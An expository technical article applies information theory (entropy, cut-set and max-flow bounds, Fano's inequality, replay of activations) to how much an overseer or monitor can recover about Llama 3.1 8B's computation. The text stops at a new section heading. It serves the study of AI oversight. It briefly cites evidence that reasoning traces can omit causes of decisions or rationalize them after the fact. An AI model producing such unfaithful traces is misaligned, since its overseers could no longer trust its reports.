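# Cut-set capacity bounds on what an overseer can extract from a neural network

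## Information, capacity and the graph of a network's computation

A cut-set bound is an upper limit on how much information can travel from one part of a network to another. If every route between the two parts crosses a given set of links, no more information can get through than those links can carry. Engineers developed such bounds for communication networks. A neural network is also a network, a large collection of values computed from one another, so similar bounds might apply to what an outsider can learn about its workings.

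*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes five language models trained to explain, in words, features inside Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. A feature here is a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The five explainer models are examples of an overseer, which is a person, program or model that tries to learn what a neural network is computing. An overseer usually sees some of the activations and wants to know something else, called the target, such as the prompt or a conclusion the model has reached. Before asking how well a particular overseer does, we can ask whether what it sees limits how many bits of information about the target any overseer could recover.

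### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The bit as a measure of uncertainty goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, where the problem is to reproduce at one place a message chosen at another. The entropy of a random quantity X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each possible value x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely messages has 3 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. Entropy is highest when all values are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number.

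Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a prompt is equally likely to concern law, medicine, cooking or sport, so its topic has 2 bits of entropy. An overseer reads one activation that is high for law and medicine and low for cooking and sport. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information between topic and activation is 1 bit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that researchers use mutual information to estimate how strongly a representation encodes a property, but that it does not directly establish a causal mechanism. The activation in the example could carry one bit about the topic even if the model never used that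 information.

A channel is anything that takes an input and produces an output whose probabilities depend on that input. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output over all permitted input distributions. The standard example is the binary symmetric channel. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces it as a noisy disk drive that flips each bit with some fixed probability p. Its capacity is 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A drive that flips 10% of its bits therefore has a capacity of about 0.53 bits per use. The other 0.47 bits are lost because, although nine bits in ten arrive intact, nobody reading the output can tell which ones were flipped.

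The drive reaches its capacity of 0.53 bits only when half the inputs are zeros and half are ones. If nine inputs in ten are zeros, the mutual information through the same drive falls to about 0.21 bits. Capacity depends only on the channel, so an analyst can use it as an upper limit without knowing how often each input occurs, but that limit may be far above what the channel conveys. The capacities of independent channels used in parallel add up, so a thousand such drives have a total capacity of about 531 bits per use.

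Shannon proved that a sender and receiver can communicate at rates close to a channel's capacity, with as few errors as they like, if they encode long messages well. A model's activations are usually not encoded for an overseer to read, so capacity limits how much the overseer can extract but does not guarantee that it can extract that much.

### Why later processing cannot help, and why missing bits force errors

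Suppose a target X influences a value Y, and a process computes Z from Y alone, perhaps with added randomness. The data-processing inequality states that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Anyone who holds Y could run the same process to obtain Z, so Z cannot contain any information about X that Y lacks. *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory* (El Gamal and Kim, 2010) proves the inequality by counting the information about X in Y and Z together in two ways. The total equals I(X;Y), because Z adds nothing once Y is known. It also equals I(X;Z) plus a nonnegative term.

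With two of the noisy drives in a row, a bit comes out wrong if exactly one drive flips it, which happens 18% of the time. The pair therefore carries about 0.32 bits, compared with 0.53 for one drive.

The inequality is guaranteed only when Z is computed from Y alone. If Z also draws on X by another route, Y no longer limits what Z can contain about X, and one has to count every route. The inequality also limits only how much information is present, not how easy it is to find. A later layer of a neural network can hold a fact in a form that a simple tool can read, even if an earlier layer held the same fact in a form that the tool could not.

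A deterministic function of X has at most as much entropy as X. Most of a language model's computation is deterministic, so in principle the same prompt produces the same activations. For anyone who already has the model's weights, the activations therefore jointly hold no more information than the prompt until the model draws a random token, even if there are millions of them.

Fano's inequality converts a shortage of bits into a minimum error rate. Let an overseer see Y, guess which of n possible values the target has, and err with probability Pₑ. Then

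H(X|Y) ≤ H(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂ n ≤ 1 + Pₑ log₂ n.

To see why, imagine a helper who corrects the guesses. The helper must report whether each guess is wrong, which takes at most H(Pₑ) bits on average, and give the right value when it is, which takes at most log₂ n bits. The guess and the correction together determine the target, so the corrections must resolve all the uncertainty about the target that remains once Y is known. If that uncertainty is large, the errors must be frequent.

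If a model receives one of 1,024 equally likely prompts, identifying the prompt takes 10 bits. An overseer that obtains 4 bits of information about the prompt is left with 6 bits of uncertainty. Fano's inequality then gives 6 ≤ 1 + 10Pₑ, where Pₑ is the probability that the overseer names the wrong prompt, so the overseer errs at least half the time. The true error rate can be much higher. If the 4 bits come from a single reading with 16 possible values, the overseer can correctly name at most 16 of the 1,024 prompts, and it fails more than 98% of the time. Fano's bound is lower because it also holds for readings that sometimes reveal the prompt completely and otherwise reveal nothing.

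### A transformer as a graph

Llama 3.1 8B is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token position the model keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, which begins as a representation of the token itself. A stack of layers then updates the vector. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the update of layer ℓ as

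h′ = h + Attention(h), followed by h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

Every component thus takes its input from the residual stream and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers pass information to one another through it.

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors derived from the residual stream. It compares the current position's query with the keys at the current and earlier positions and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values and writes the result into the current position's stream. A head at layer 3 can draw only on what other positions hold at that same depth, not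 on their later layers (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and the scores into probabilities. The surrounding program usually draws the next token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model on the new position. It stores the keys and values from all earlier positions to avoid recomputing them. Anything an earlier position contributes to a later one must therefore pass through these stored keys and values or through the tokens themselves.

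The sizes below come from the configuration listed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same main dimensions but rounds the vocabulary size to 128,000.

| Part of Llama 3.1 8B | Size |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at each position | 4,096 numbers |
| Layers | 32 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32, with 128 numbers each |
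| Key-value heads per layer | 8, with a 128-number key and a 128-number value each |
| MLP neurons per layer | 14,336 |
| Vocabulary | 128,256 tokens |
| Maximum input length | 131,072 positions |
| Number format | bfloat16, 16 bits per number |

Each group of four attention heads shares one set of keys and values. Meta chose this design to speed up the model and shrink its store of keys and values. The store still grows by 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per position, sixteen times the width of the residual stream. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reports a total of 16.8 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens in Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture.

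A model's computation can be represented as a directed graph without loops, in which the nodes are intermediate values and an edge runs from each value to any other that the model computes from it. Barez and colleagues use such a graph to define a circuit as a subgraph whose components jointly produce some behaviour, and they describe its edges as information flow. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. This is compatible with the separate role of keys and values, since the model computes them from the residual stream. However, a single position's vector is seldom a bottleneck, because information can bypass it through attention heads at other positions. A cut that blocks those routes must include the vectors at all positions.

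The graph does not include a capacity in bits for each edge. Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream's dimensions "bandwidth" and expect demand for it to be very high. In the example model, 16 layers contain 229,376 MLP neurons, and at any one position all of them write into the same 4,096 numbers. But the number of dimensions does not limit the number of bits, because one real number can in principle hold unlimited information. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) charts the connections among all attention heads, neurons and embedding matrices of several models, and scores each connection by how much one component reads of what another wrote. These scores help identify which edges matter, but they are not capacities, so they cannot be used in a bound in bits.

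### Maximum flow and minimum cut

Once each edge has a capacity, an old and well-understood method gives the upper limit for the whole graph. An example graph has four nodes: the target T, two intermediate nodes A and B, and the overseer O. The edge capacities, in bits, are T→A 5, T→B 1, A→B 1, A→O 2 and B→O 4. A cut divides the nodes into a group that contains T and a group that contains O, and its capacity is the total capacity of the edges that lead from the first group to the second. The example graph has four cuts.

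| Nodes on the target's side | Edges that cross | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| T | T→A, T→B | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| T, A | T→B, A→B, A→O | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| T, B | T→A, B→O | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| T, A, B | A→O, B→O | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The target T can send 6 bits and the overseer O can receive 6, but only 4 can get from T to O. To deliver all 4, T can send 3 bits to A and 1 to B. A then sends 2 of its bits to O and 1 to B, and B forwards its 2 bits to O. The edge from A to B does not count toward the 9-bit cut because, in that cut, A is on the overseer's side and B is on the target's.

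In general, the largest possible flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. El Gamal and Kim credit this max-flow min-cut theorem to Ford and Fulkerson and to Elias, Feinstein and Shannon, all in 1956. The capacity of any cut is an upper bound on the flow, so an analyst can bound the flow without finding the smallest cut. Cuts with smaller capacity give tighter bounds.

The theorem in this form assumes noiseless links and nodes that only forward the message. A transformer's nodes also add, multiply, discard and copy numbers. All 32 attention heads in a layer receive the same vector of 4,096 numbers, so a sum over the edges to those heads would count the numbers 32 times. Treating the vector as a single node that every path must cross counts them once. The more general cut-set theorem allows noisy links and nodes that do more than forward, and it bounds mutual information instead of flow.

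## The cut-set bound and whether it holds for a neural network

The general cut-set theorem concerns a network in which each node k repeatedly sends a signal X_k and receives a signal Y_k. Links can be noisy, one signal can reach several nodes, and several signals can interfere at one receiver. A source node has a message for a destination node, and R is the number of message bits per step that can arrive with a vanishing chance of error. To apply the theorem, an analyst divides the nodes into an upstream group U, which contains the source, and a downstream group D, which contains the destination. El Gamal and Kim prove that for any achievable R there is some joint distribution of the signals for which

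R ≤ I(X_U; Y_D | X_D)

at every such division. The right-hand side is the information that the signals received downstream give about the signals sent upstream, when one already knows what the downstream nodes are sending. A single distribution has to satisfy the inequality for all the cuts together.

If several sources send to one destination, the left-hand side becomes the sum of the rates of all sources in U, as in *Improved Capacity Approximations for Gaussian Relay Networks* (2013). If every link is separate and noiseless, the right-hand side is at most the total capacity of the links that cross the cut, which is the ordinary cut capacity.

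### The proof

Let the message M be equally likely to take any of 2^(nR) values, and let the network run for n steps. The proof bounds the information about M available to all the downstream nodes together, which is at least as much as is available to the destination.

1. The entropy of the message is nR bits. It equals the information that the downstream signals give about M plus the uncertainty that remains. By Fano's inequality, the remaining uncertainty per step goes to zero if the error rate does.
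2. The chain rule splits the information about M into one term for each step i: the information that the signals received at step i give about M, given all signals that D received earlier.
3. The downstream nodes compute what they send at step i from what they received earlier. Adding their current transmissions X_D to the condition therefore changes nothing.
4. Each term can only grow if we ask for information about more things. So we ask what the received signals reveal about M, the earlier downstream signals and the current upstream transmissions X_U, all taken together.
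5. The links have no memory: once X_U and X_D are known, the message and the past have no further influence on what arrives at step i. The term shrinks to I(X_U; Y_D | X_D) for that step.
6. The average of these terms over the n steps is at most the value of the same expression for the average distribution of the signals. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

Only steps 3 and 5 depend on how the network works. Step 3 requires every node to respond with a delay, and step 5 requires links without memory.

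### Two cuts of the relay channel

The relay channel has a sender, a receiver and one relay. The sender transmits X, the relay receives Y₁ and transmits X₁, and the receiver gets Y. Two cuts separate the sender from the receiver.

| Upstream side | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| Sender | I(X; Y, Y₁ given X₁) |
| Sender and relay | I(X, X₁; Y) |

Suppose the sender transmits one bit per step. The receiver and the relay each miss half of these bits, independently and at random, and the relay has a separate link to the receiver that can carry 0.2 bits per step. Both miss the same bit a quarter of the time, so the cut around the sender has a capacity of 0.75 bits per step. The cut around the receiver has a capacity of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 bits per step, and this is the cut-set bound because it is the smaller of the two. If the relay's link could carry 0.3 bits per step, the capacity of the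 cut around the receiver would rise to 0.8 and the bound would be 0.75.

The relay could reach 0.7 by forwarding only the bits that the receiver missed, but it has no record of which ones those were. El Gamal and Kim show that the capacity of any relay channel equals the cut-set bound when feedback gives the relay access to what the receiver received.

Nobody has a computable general formula for the capacity of a relay channel without feedback. The cut-set bound is exact when the receiver's signal is a noisier version of the relay's. It is also exact when the relay's signal is a noisier version of the receiver's, in which case the relay doesn't help, and for a few other classes of channel.

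The cut-set bound is too high in the ordinary case where links add Gaussian noise. *Cut-Set Bound Is Loose for Gaussian Relay Networks* (2016) treats a relay that receives the sender's signal as clearly as the receiver does and has a noiseless link of R₀ bits per step to the receiver. If a of those bits describe the relay's own noise, the relay can add at most R₀ − a bits to what the receiver gets directly. But if the relay forwarded none of its noise, the receiver could work out the relay's message alone, so the relay would add nothing. The paper makes this precise with a second limit on the relay's contribution, a + 1.70√a. For R₀ = 0.2, the two limits meet at about 0.189 bits, which is the most the relay can add, whereas the cut around the receiver allows 0.2 bits.

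El Gamal, Gohari and Nair (2021), in *A Strengthened Cutset Upper Bound on the Capacity of the Relay Channel*, prove a bound that is strictly lower than the cut-set bound for every Gaussian relay channel whose three links all have nonzero strength. They trace part of the slack in the cut-set bound to the usual proof for the cut around the sender, which discards a term that measures how far the signals received at one step depend on those received earlier. The uncertainty about the capacity can be large. If signal and noise have equal power on all three links, the formulas in their paper give a cut-set bound of 0.79 bits per step, while the better of two standard relaying schemes reaches 0.58.

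### The theorem's assumptions and a trained network

An engineer applying the theorem can choose what each node sends. In a neural network, training has already fixed what each node sends, and for a purpose other than informing an overseer. The theorem's assumptions therefore must be checked separately, and some matter much more than others.

The cut-set bound is a valid upper limit even if the encoders can't be freely chosen and the blocks are short. The theorem covers every possible encoder, including whatever the trained weights compute, and its limit on mutual information holds for any number of steps. Freely chosen encoders and long blocks matter for reaching the limit. El Gamal and Kim give an example, due to Sato, in which the cut-set bound is exact and equals 1.162 bits per step. Without help from the relay, the sender can get 1 bit per step across. The best relay that responds only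 to the last symbol it received raises this to 1.044, and the best relay that responds to the last two raises it to 1.055. Reaching 1.162 takes codes over long blocks. A layer of a trained network is more like the simple relays than like a block code, since it applies one fixed function to whatever arrives.

The assumption that messages are independent is less harmless. The words of a prompt depend on one another, so an overseer who sees the second half of a sentence can often guess part of the first half even if nothing about the first half crosses the cut. Because a cut limits only what crosses it, an analyst has to add separately what the overseer could infer from material already on its own side.

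The links of a transformer have memory (the stored keys and values), so an analyst cannot treat successive positions as repeated uses of the same memoryless channel, but can treat the whole run, with all its positions, as a single use. The links also have no noise unless someone adds it. The theorem covers deterministic links, but the bound is then finite only if the numbers have limited precision or the analyst assumes some noise.

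The cut-set formula assumes that relays respond with a delay, and it can fail without that assumption. Suppose the receiver gets Y = X + X₁ + Z, where all quantities are bits, addition is modulo 2, and Z is a fair coin flip that the relay observes. If the relay can respond only at the next step, its signal X₁ doesn't help, because Z is drawn afresh at each step. The receiver learns nothing about X, and the cut-set bound is correctly zero. But a relay that responds immediately can send X₁ = Z, which cancels the noise and leaves Y = X. One bit per step then crosses a cut for which the formula gives zero. A neural network's units respond to an input within the same pass, so an analyst can't assume that the relay-network formula remains valid when the relays are replaced by parts of a transformer.

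### A separating set of values

A simpler argument avoids these difficulties. Let T be the target, O what the overseer observes, and S a set of values inside the network. Suppose that S separates T from O, in the sense that once S is known, T has no further bearing on O. Then

I(T; O) ≤ I(T; S) ≤ H(S).

The first inequality is the data-processing inequality applied to the whole set S. The second holds because I(T; S) equals H(S) minus the uncertainty about S that remains when T is known, and that uncertainty is never negative for values of finite precision. Neither inequality depends on the architecture, linearity, independent messages or how many times the model runs. The weights are treated as fixed and known, so having them gives an overseer no other way to get information about the target.

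The hard part is making sure that S separates the target from the overseer, because checking only forward paths from the target can miss information they share. For example, if the target is an activation at layer 20 and the overseer reads layer 10, no forward path leads from the target to the overseer. The two layers may still share a great deal of information because both depend on the prompt. The safe procedure is to trace paths from the prompt and from any random draws that affect the target. If S separates all of these from the overseer, it also separates everything the model computes from them.

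A value that bypasses S can help the overseer recover the target T even if that value is independent of T. Let T and K be independent fair bits, let S be their sum modulo 2, and let the overseer observe O = (S, K). Every forward path from T to the overseer crosses S, yet S alone gives no information about T, so I(T; S) = 0. The overseer can add K to S modulo 2 and recover T exactly, so I(T; O) = 1 bit. In a language model, K might be some other part of the prompt.

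The limit H(S) still holds in this example. The overseer learns at most what S and K jointly reveal about the target, which is

I(T; S, K) = I(T; K) + I(T; S | K) = 0 + I(T; S | K) ≤ H(S).

The cut-set theorem conditions on the downstream signals X_D for the same reason. H(S) is therefore the more robust limit in practice, since it requires only that whatever bypasses S is independent of the target. I(T; S) can be much smaller, but it is a valid limit only if nothing relevant bypasses S.

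Suppose an overseer of Llama 3.1 8B reads only what the model computes after layer 16. The residual-stream vectors after layer 16, at all positions, form a separating set because the later layers compute everything from them. Once the model starts to generate text, the set must also include the vectors at the new positions. This is because layers 1 to 16 at a new position read stored keys and values from the prompt, which do not pass through the prompt's own vectors after layer 16.

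This argument doesn't show that an overseer can get close to the limit. For example, a thousand activations could all be copies of a single yes-or-no judgment. Their 16-bit formats would allow 16,000 bits, but an overseer who read them all would learn only 1 bit. Shannon's proof that rates near capacity are achievable doesn't help here, because nobody designed the activations as a code for the overseer. The argument can therefore rule out full recovery when H(S) is small, but a large H(S) is not evidence that recovery is possible.

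### Networks that compute functions

The receiver in a relay channel must recover the message, but a neural network mostly computes new values from its inputs, and an overseer may want only one attribute of a prompt. Appuswamy, Franceschetti and colleagues (2010) study this kind of problem in *Network Coding for Computing*. In their networks, several sources produce independent messages, noiseless links carry one symbol per use, and intermediate nodes may compute anything from what they receive. A single receiver must always obtain the correct value of a function f of the messages. The computing capacity is the greatest average number of times the receiver can obtain f per use of the network.

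Their extended min-cut counts only the distinctions that matter for f. Two combinations of inputs behind a cut belong to the same class if exchanging one for the other never changes f, whatever the remaining sources produce. If f is a sum and two one-bit sources lie behind the cut, the inputs 01 and 10 belong together, and there are three classes instead of four combinations. To compute f k times in n uses, a cut of c binary links must be able to show a different pattern for each of the r^k sequences of classes, where r is the number of classes. It can show 2^(nc) patterns. Hence

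k/n ≤ c / log₂ r,

and the extended min-cut is the smallest value of the right-hand side over all cuts. For the two bits and their sum, the links must carry log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per evaluation, compared with 2 bits to deliver both inputs.

The computing capacity equals this min-cut when the receiver must recover all the messages, when f is a linear function over a finite field, and for any f when the network is a tree (with parallel links allowed). Outside these cases it can be lower. In one of the paper's examples, three sources each hold a stream of bits, and the receiver must compute their ordinary sum. Sources 1 and 2 have one link each to the receiver, and source 3 can reach it only through them. The extended min-cut is 1, but the capacity is 2/(1 + log₂ 3), or about 0.77.

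The loss occurs because the links have to carry distinctions that the receiver doesn't need. Suppose source 3 holds a 0. A total of 1 can then come from either source 1 or source 2, and the links have to carry a different pattern in each case. The same happens with a total of 2. The links therefore need at least 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 patterns per evaluation, although the receiver distinguishes only four totals. Two links offer 4^n patterns in n uses, so k evaluations require 4^n ≥ 6^k, which gives the figure of 0.77 for k/n. In the best code, source 1 adds in half of source 3's bits and source 2 adds in the other half.

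The gap can be far wider in a network where M sources each have one direct link to the receiver and 20 links to a shared relay, which has 20 links to the receiver. The receiver must again compute the sum of the sources' bits. With 11 or more sources, the extended min-cut stays at about 8.6 evaluations per use, but the capacity approaches 1 as M grows. At any rate above 1, each source has several messages that look the same on its direct link, so the receiver can distinguish them only through the relay. The number of different sums these messages can produce grows with M, but the relay still has only 20 links to the receiver. Appuswamy and colleagues prove that increasing both the number of sources and the number of relay links can make the capacity an arbitrarily small fraction of the min-cut.

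The original paper wrongly presented the extended min-cut as an upper limit for every function and every network. *Comments on Cut-Set Bounds on Network Function Computation* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2015) gives a network that exceeds this limit. Three sources hold bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the receiver wants x₁x₂ + x₃ modulo 2. Each source has one link to the receiver and one to a middle node, which has a single link to the receiver. In one use of the network, the sources send one set of bits to the middle node, which computes the function and forwards the answer, and they send another set directly to the receiver. The receiver therefore gets two evaluations per use, while the old formula allows only 1.5.

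The cut responsible for the figure of 1.5 separates sources 1 and 3 from the receiver, and consists of the direct links from those sources and the link from the middle node. All four combinations of x₁ and x₃ fall into different classes, because any two of them give different results for some value of x₂. But the middle node also receives x₂. If x₂ is 0, only x₃ matters, and if x₂ is 1, only the sum of x₁ and x₃ matters, so two patterns are enough in either case. The old proof wrongly assumed that the links in the cut had to carry enough information to cover every value of x₂ at once.

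Huang and colleagues correct the bound by fixing the values of any other sources whose messages can reach the cut, counting the classes that remain, and taking the largest count over all such values. For this network the corrected bound is 2, which the code above achieves. The old bound remains valid for trees and for a receiver that wants all the messages. The examples with sums also still hold, because two unequal partial sums never become interchangeable, whatever the other terms are.

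Even the corrected bound is often loose, and in the three-source example it still gives 1 instead of 0.77. In *Improved Upper Bound on the Network Function Computing Capacity*, Guang, Yeung and colleagues (2017) derive a tighter bound that also applies to any function and any network. It takes into account how the parts of a cut divide the sources between them. In the three-source network, removing either link into the receiver cuts off one source, but source 3 is cut off only when both are removed. Their bound gives the exact capacity there, and was the first to do so for a sum on a network that is not a tree. They also prove that no code attains the bound exactly for another network, where the receiver must compute the maximum of the sources' bits, but they leave open whether codes can come arbitrarily close.

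For an overseer, the limit H(S) needs no such correction. If the target is a function of the prompt, a separating set limits the information about it just as before. But the results on computing capacity show that when nodes compute, even the smallest cut may give a limit several times higher than any design could achieve, regardless of what training found. Counting classes also gives a lower limit on the number of states a separating set must have. If a model always reports the sum of two bits correctly, any set of values that separates both bits from its answer must be able to take at least three different states. An overseer with access to such a set then knows that the sum is encoded somewhere in those values.

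### Capacities in series and in parallel

Foggo and Yu (2020), in *On the Maximum Mutual Information Capacity of Neural Architectures*, propose two rules for combining the capacities of individual layers, which would avoid searching the whole graph. The capacity of channels in series is the smallest of their capacities, and the capacity of channels in parallel is the sum. The same rules hold for minimum cuts, because a chain can be cut at its lowest-capacity link, but parallel branches must all be cut.

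Their capacity is the largest mutual information between a network's input and its last hidden layer that any choice of weights could produce. They assume that the input is Gaussian and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the last layer only. They also limit the size of the weights, since otherwise the network could make its signal arbitrarily strong compared with the noise. Let F be the largest permitted sum of squared entries in the product of all the weight matrices, and let N be the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input. If all directions of the input are independent and have variance 1, their formula reduces to

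(N/2) log₂(1 + F/(Nσ²)).

With F = 30 and σ² = 1, a network whose layers are all 100 units wide has a capacity of 18.9 bits. If one layer has only 10 units, the capacity falls to 10 bits. When the directions of the input have different variances, the best weights favour those that vary most. Rectified linear units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Networks of these units give the same result, because large enough biases keep nearly all the inputs positive. The paper uses the rule for parallel channels in analysing convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to separate blocks of the input, so the blocks' capacities add up.

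These limits apply to an architecture, and a particular trained network may be far below them. The series rule also overestimates capacity when every stage adds noise. El Gamal and Kim show that two noisy channels in a row have the smaller of the two capacities, but only because a relay between them decodes the message and re-encodes it. Without that step, noise accumulates, as it did with the two disk drives in a row. Neural network layers do not ordinarily decode and re-encode, so the minimum is a safe upper limit but usually a poor estimate.

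For a transformer, the more serious gap is that Foggo and Yu leave skip connections to future work. A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output, and the residual stream consists of such connections. In Llama 3.1 8B, each position supplies a layer's attention heads with values totaling 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers. The attention part is not in series with the rest of the model, because the position's stream of 4,096 numbers goes around it and continues to the next layer. Cutting the attention part alone therefore doesn't separate the layer's input from its output, so the 1,024 numbers are not a bottleneck. The capacity of the layer's output is not the sum of the two figures either, because both routes end in the same 4,096 numbers.

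## Stating what is to be recovered and what the overseer can see

To calculate how much of the computation an overseer can recover, an analyst first needs to specify the target T, the observation O and the overseer's prior knowledge K. The observation then provides I(T; O | K) bits about the target on average. This cannot exceed H(T | K), the overseer's uncertainty about the target before observing O. A cut rules out full recovery only if its capacity is below H(T | K), so the analyst needs to know H(T | K) before computing any capacities.

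### Four possible targets

Suppose the target is a 100-token prompt to Llama 3.1 8B. Its entropy depends on which prompts people send, not on the model. If all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely, each would contribute log₂ 128,256 = 16.97 bits, and the prompt would have 1,697 bits. Real text is much more predictable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) used the instruction-tuned version of the model to generate answers to 2,000 chat prompts, excluding unlikely tokens from sampling. The average negative log-likelihood was 0.51 per token, which is about 0.74 bits if the paper used natural logarithms, as is usual. Human prompts are probably less predictable than the model's own answers, but they should still have far fewer than 17 bits per token.

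For an overseer who has the weights, the joint entropy of all the activations on one input equals that of the text the model processes, which is at most 1,697 bits for the 100-token prompt. This is because the text determines the activations, and the vector that enters the first layer at each position identifies the token there. The activations take up far more space in memory, where the residual-stream vectors after the 32 layers alone occupy 2.1 million bits per position.

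A single attribute has much less entropy. A yes-or-no attribute has at most 1 bit, and one that is present in 1% of runs has 0.08 bits. The capacity of a cut must therefore be very low to prevent the overseer from recovering the attribute. A rare attribute has low entropy even if it matters a great deal. Entropy is defined only when a rule gives the attribute a value on every run, so "whether the model is being deceptive" has no defined entropy until someone specifies which runs count as deceptive.

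The function that the weights implement has zero entropy for anyone who has the weights. For anyone else, its entropy depends on which functions seemed possible beforehand. Eight billion 16-bit weights limit it to 128 billion bits, but it can be lower because different weights can implement the same function. For example, reordering the 14,336 neurons in an MLP, along with their connections, changes its output only by rounding error. If all orders are equally likely beforehand, the order accounts for about 5.7 million bits across the 32 layers, and none of these bits describe the function. The function also stays the same from run to run, so an overseer can gather information about it over many queries and learn more in total than the limit for one run.

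### Four kinds of access

An overseer may see only the output text, the text and a reasoning trace, some of the activations, or everything. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that a model writes on the way to its answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and see the outputs, sometimes with the trace. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as a subset of activations or the probabilities of output tokens. White-box access covers all activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning. The paper reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

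*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats these levels as cumulative, so moving up a level cannot reduce the information available about a target. It lists training data, source code and company documents separately, as "outside-the-box" access. In this report's terms, such material usually adds to the overseer's prior knowledge K rather than to the observation O.

How much a reasoning trace adds depends on the target. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) considers a monitor looking for one attribute, and defines the trace's benefit as the gain in accuracy over a monitor that sees only the prompt. Its analysis centers on I(trace; output | prompt). If the prompt and output together determine the attribute, then by the data-processing inequality the trace can add at most this much information about the attribute to what the prompt gives. In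 that case, a trace that is conditionally independent of the output given the prompt adds nothing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models to increase the same quantity, so that the trace keeps distinctions that matter for the output.

A trace that is informative about the output may still be a poor record of the computation. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites evidence that traces can omit causes of a decision or contain after-the-fact rationalizations of it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studies grade-school mathematics and argues that a model can need its trace to get the answer right even when the derivation in the trace is wrong.

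### The replay argument

Let W be the weights, X the prompt and R the random seed, a number that determines all the random draws in a run. Every activation A is a function of these three, so

H(A | W, X, R) = 0.

An overseer that has the prompt and the random draws can obtain every activation by running the network again, even if a developer hides them all. It can then compute any attribute that is a function of the activations. No cut can limit this overseer, because a cut must separate the overseer from the prompt and the random draws, and it already has both.

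Karvonen and colleagues use replay to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. Their verifier needs the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. To recover the activations, the verifier can use a log of the generated text in place of the seed. It feeds the prompt and the logged text through the network in a single pass, which gives the activations at all positions and typically processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation. An overseer with the weights and the prompt can therefore use a trace to recover the whole computation that produced it, while an overseer without the weights gets only the text.

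For Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier's predicted token matched the logged one about 99% of the time with the right seed and 76% with a wrong one. The verifier predicted each token from the logged text before it, so a mismatch did not affect later predictions. Regenerating the text from the seed alone is less reliable, since if each token independently had a 1% chance of a mismatch, only 37% of 100-token outputs would match the log exactly.

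The mismatches come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can slightly change the sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this order depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. In its test, 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model that always chose the most likely token produced 80 different completions, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. Keeping the order the same for every batch size made all 1,000 completions identical, but in a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this method took 42 seconds instead of 26.

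Eighty outcomes have at most log₂ 80 = 6.3 bits of entropy, which is small for 1,000-token completions. An overseer who has the logged text but cannot reproduce the order of additions can still recover the activations up to rounding error.

The table shows how much uncertainty about the activations remains, apart from rounding, when an overseer lacks something.

| What the overseer has | Remaining uncertainty about the activations |
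|---|---|
| Weights, prompt, and either the seed or the generated text | None |
| Weights and prompt | The entropy of the generated text, about 370 bits for 500 tokens at 0.74 bits each |
| Weights and generated text | The entropy of the prompt, given that text |
| Prompt and generated text | Depends on which weights seemed possible, and includes the order of the neurons |

An overseer who lacks the weights cannot tell from any amount of text which neuron holds which value, because reordering the neurons leaves the text unchanged. If the overseer lacks the prompt, the remaining uncertainty may be large or small, and a cut between the prompt and the overseer can limit how much the overseer can recover.

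An overseer that has all the information it needs can still be limited by computation and understanding. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so their conditional entropy given the product is zero, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. Similarly, an overseer who replays a network's computation gets billions of numbers with no explanation of what they represent. Time is also a constraint. Two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, but a limit in bits would have been the same if they had had a year.

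### When the overseer sees only some of the activations

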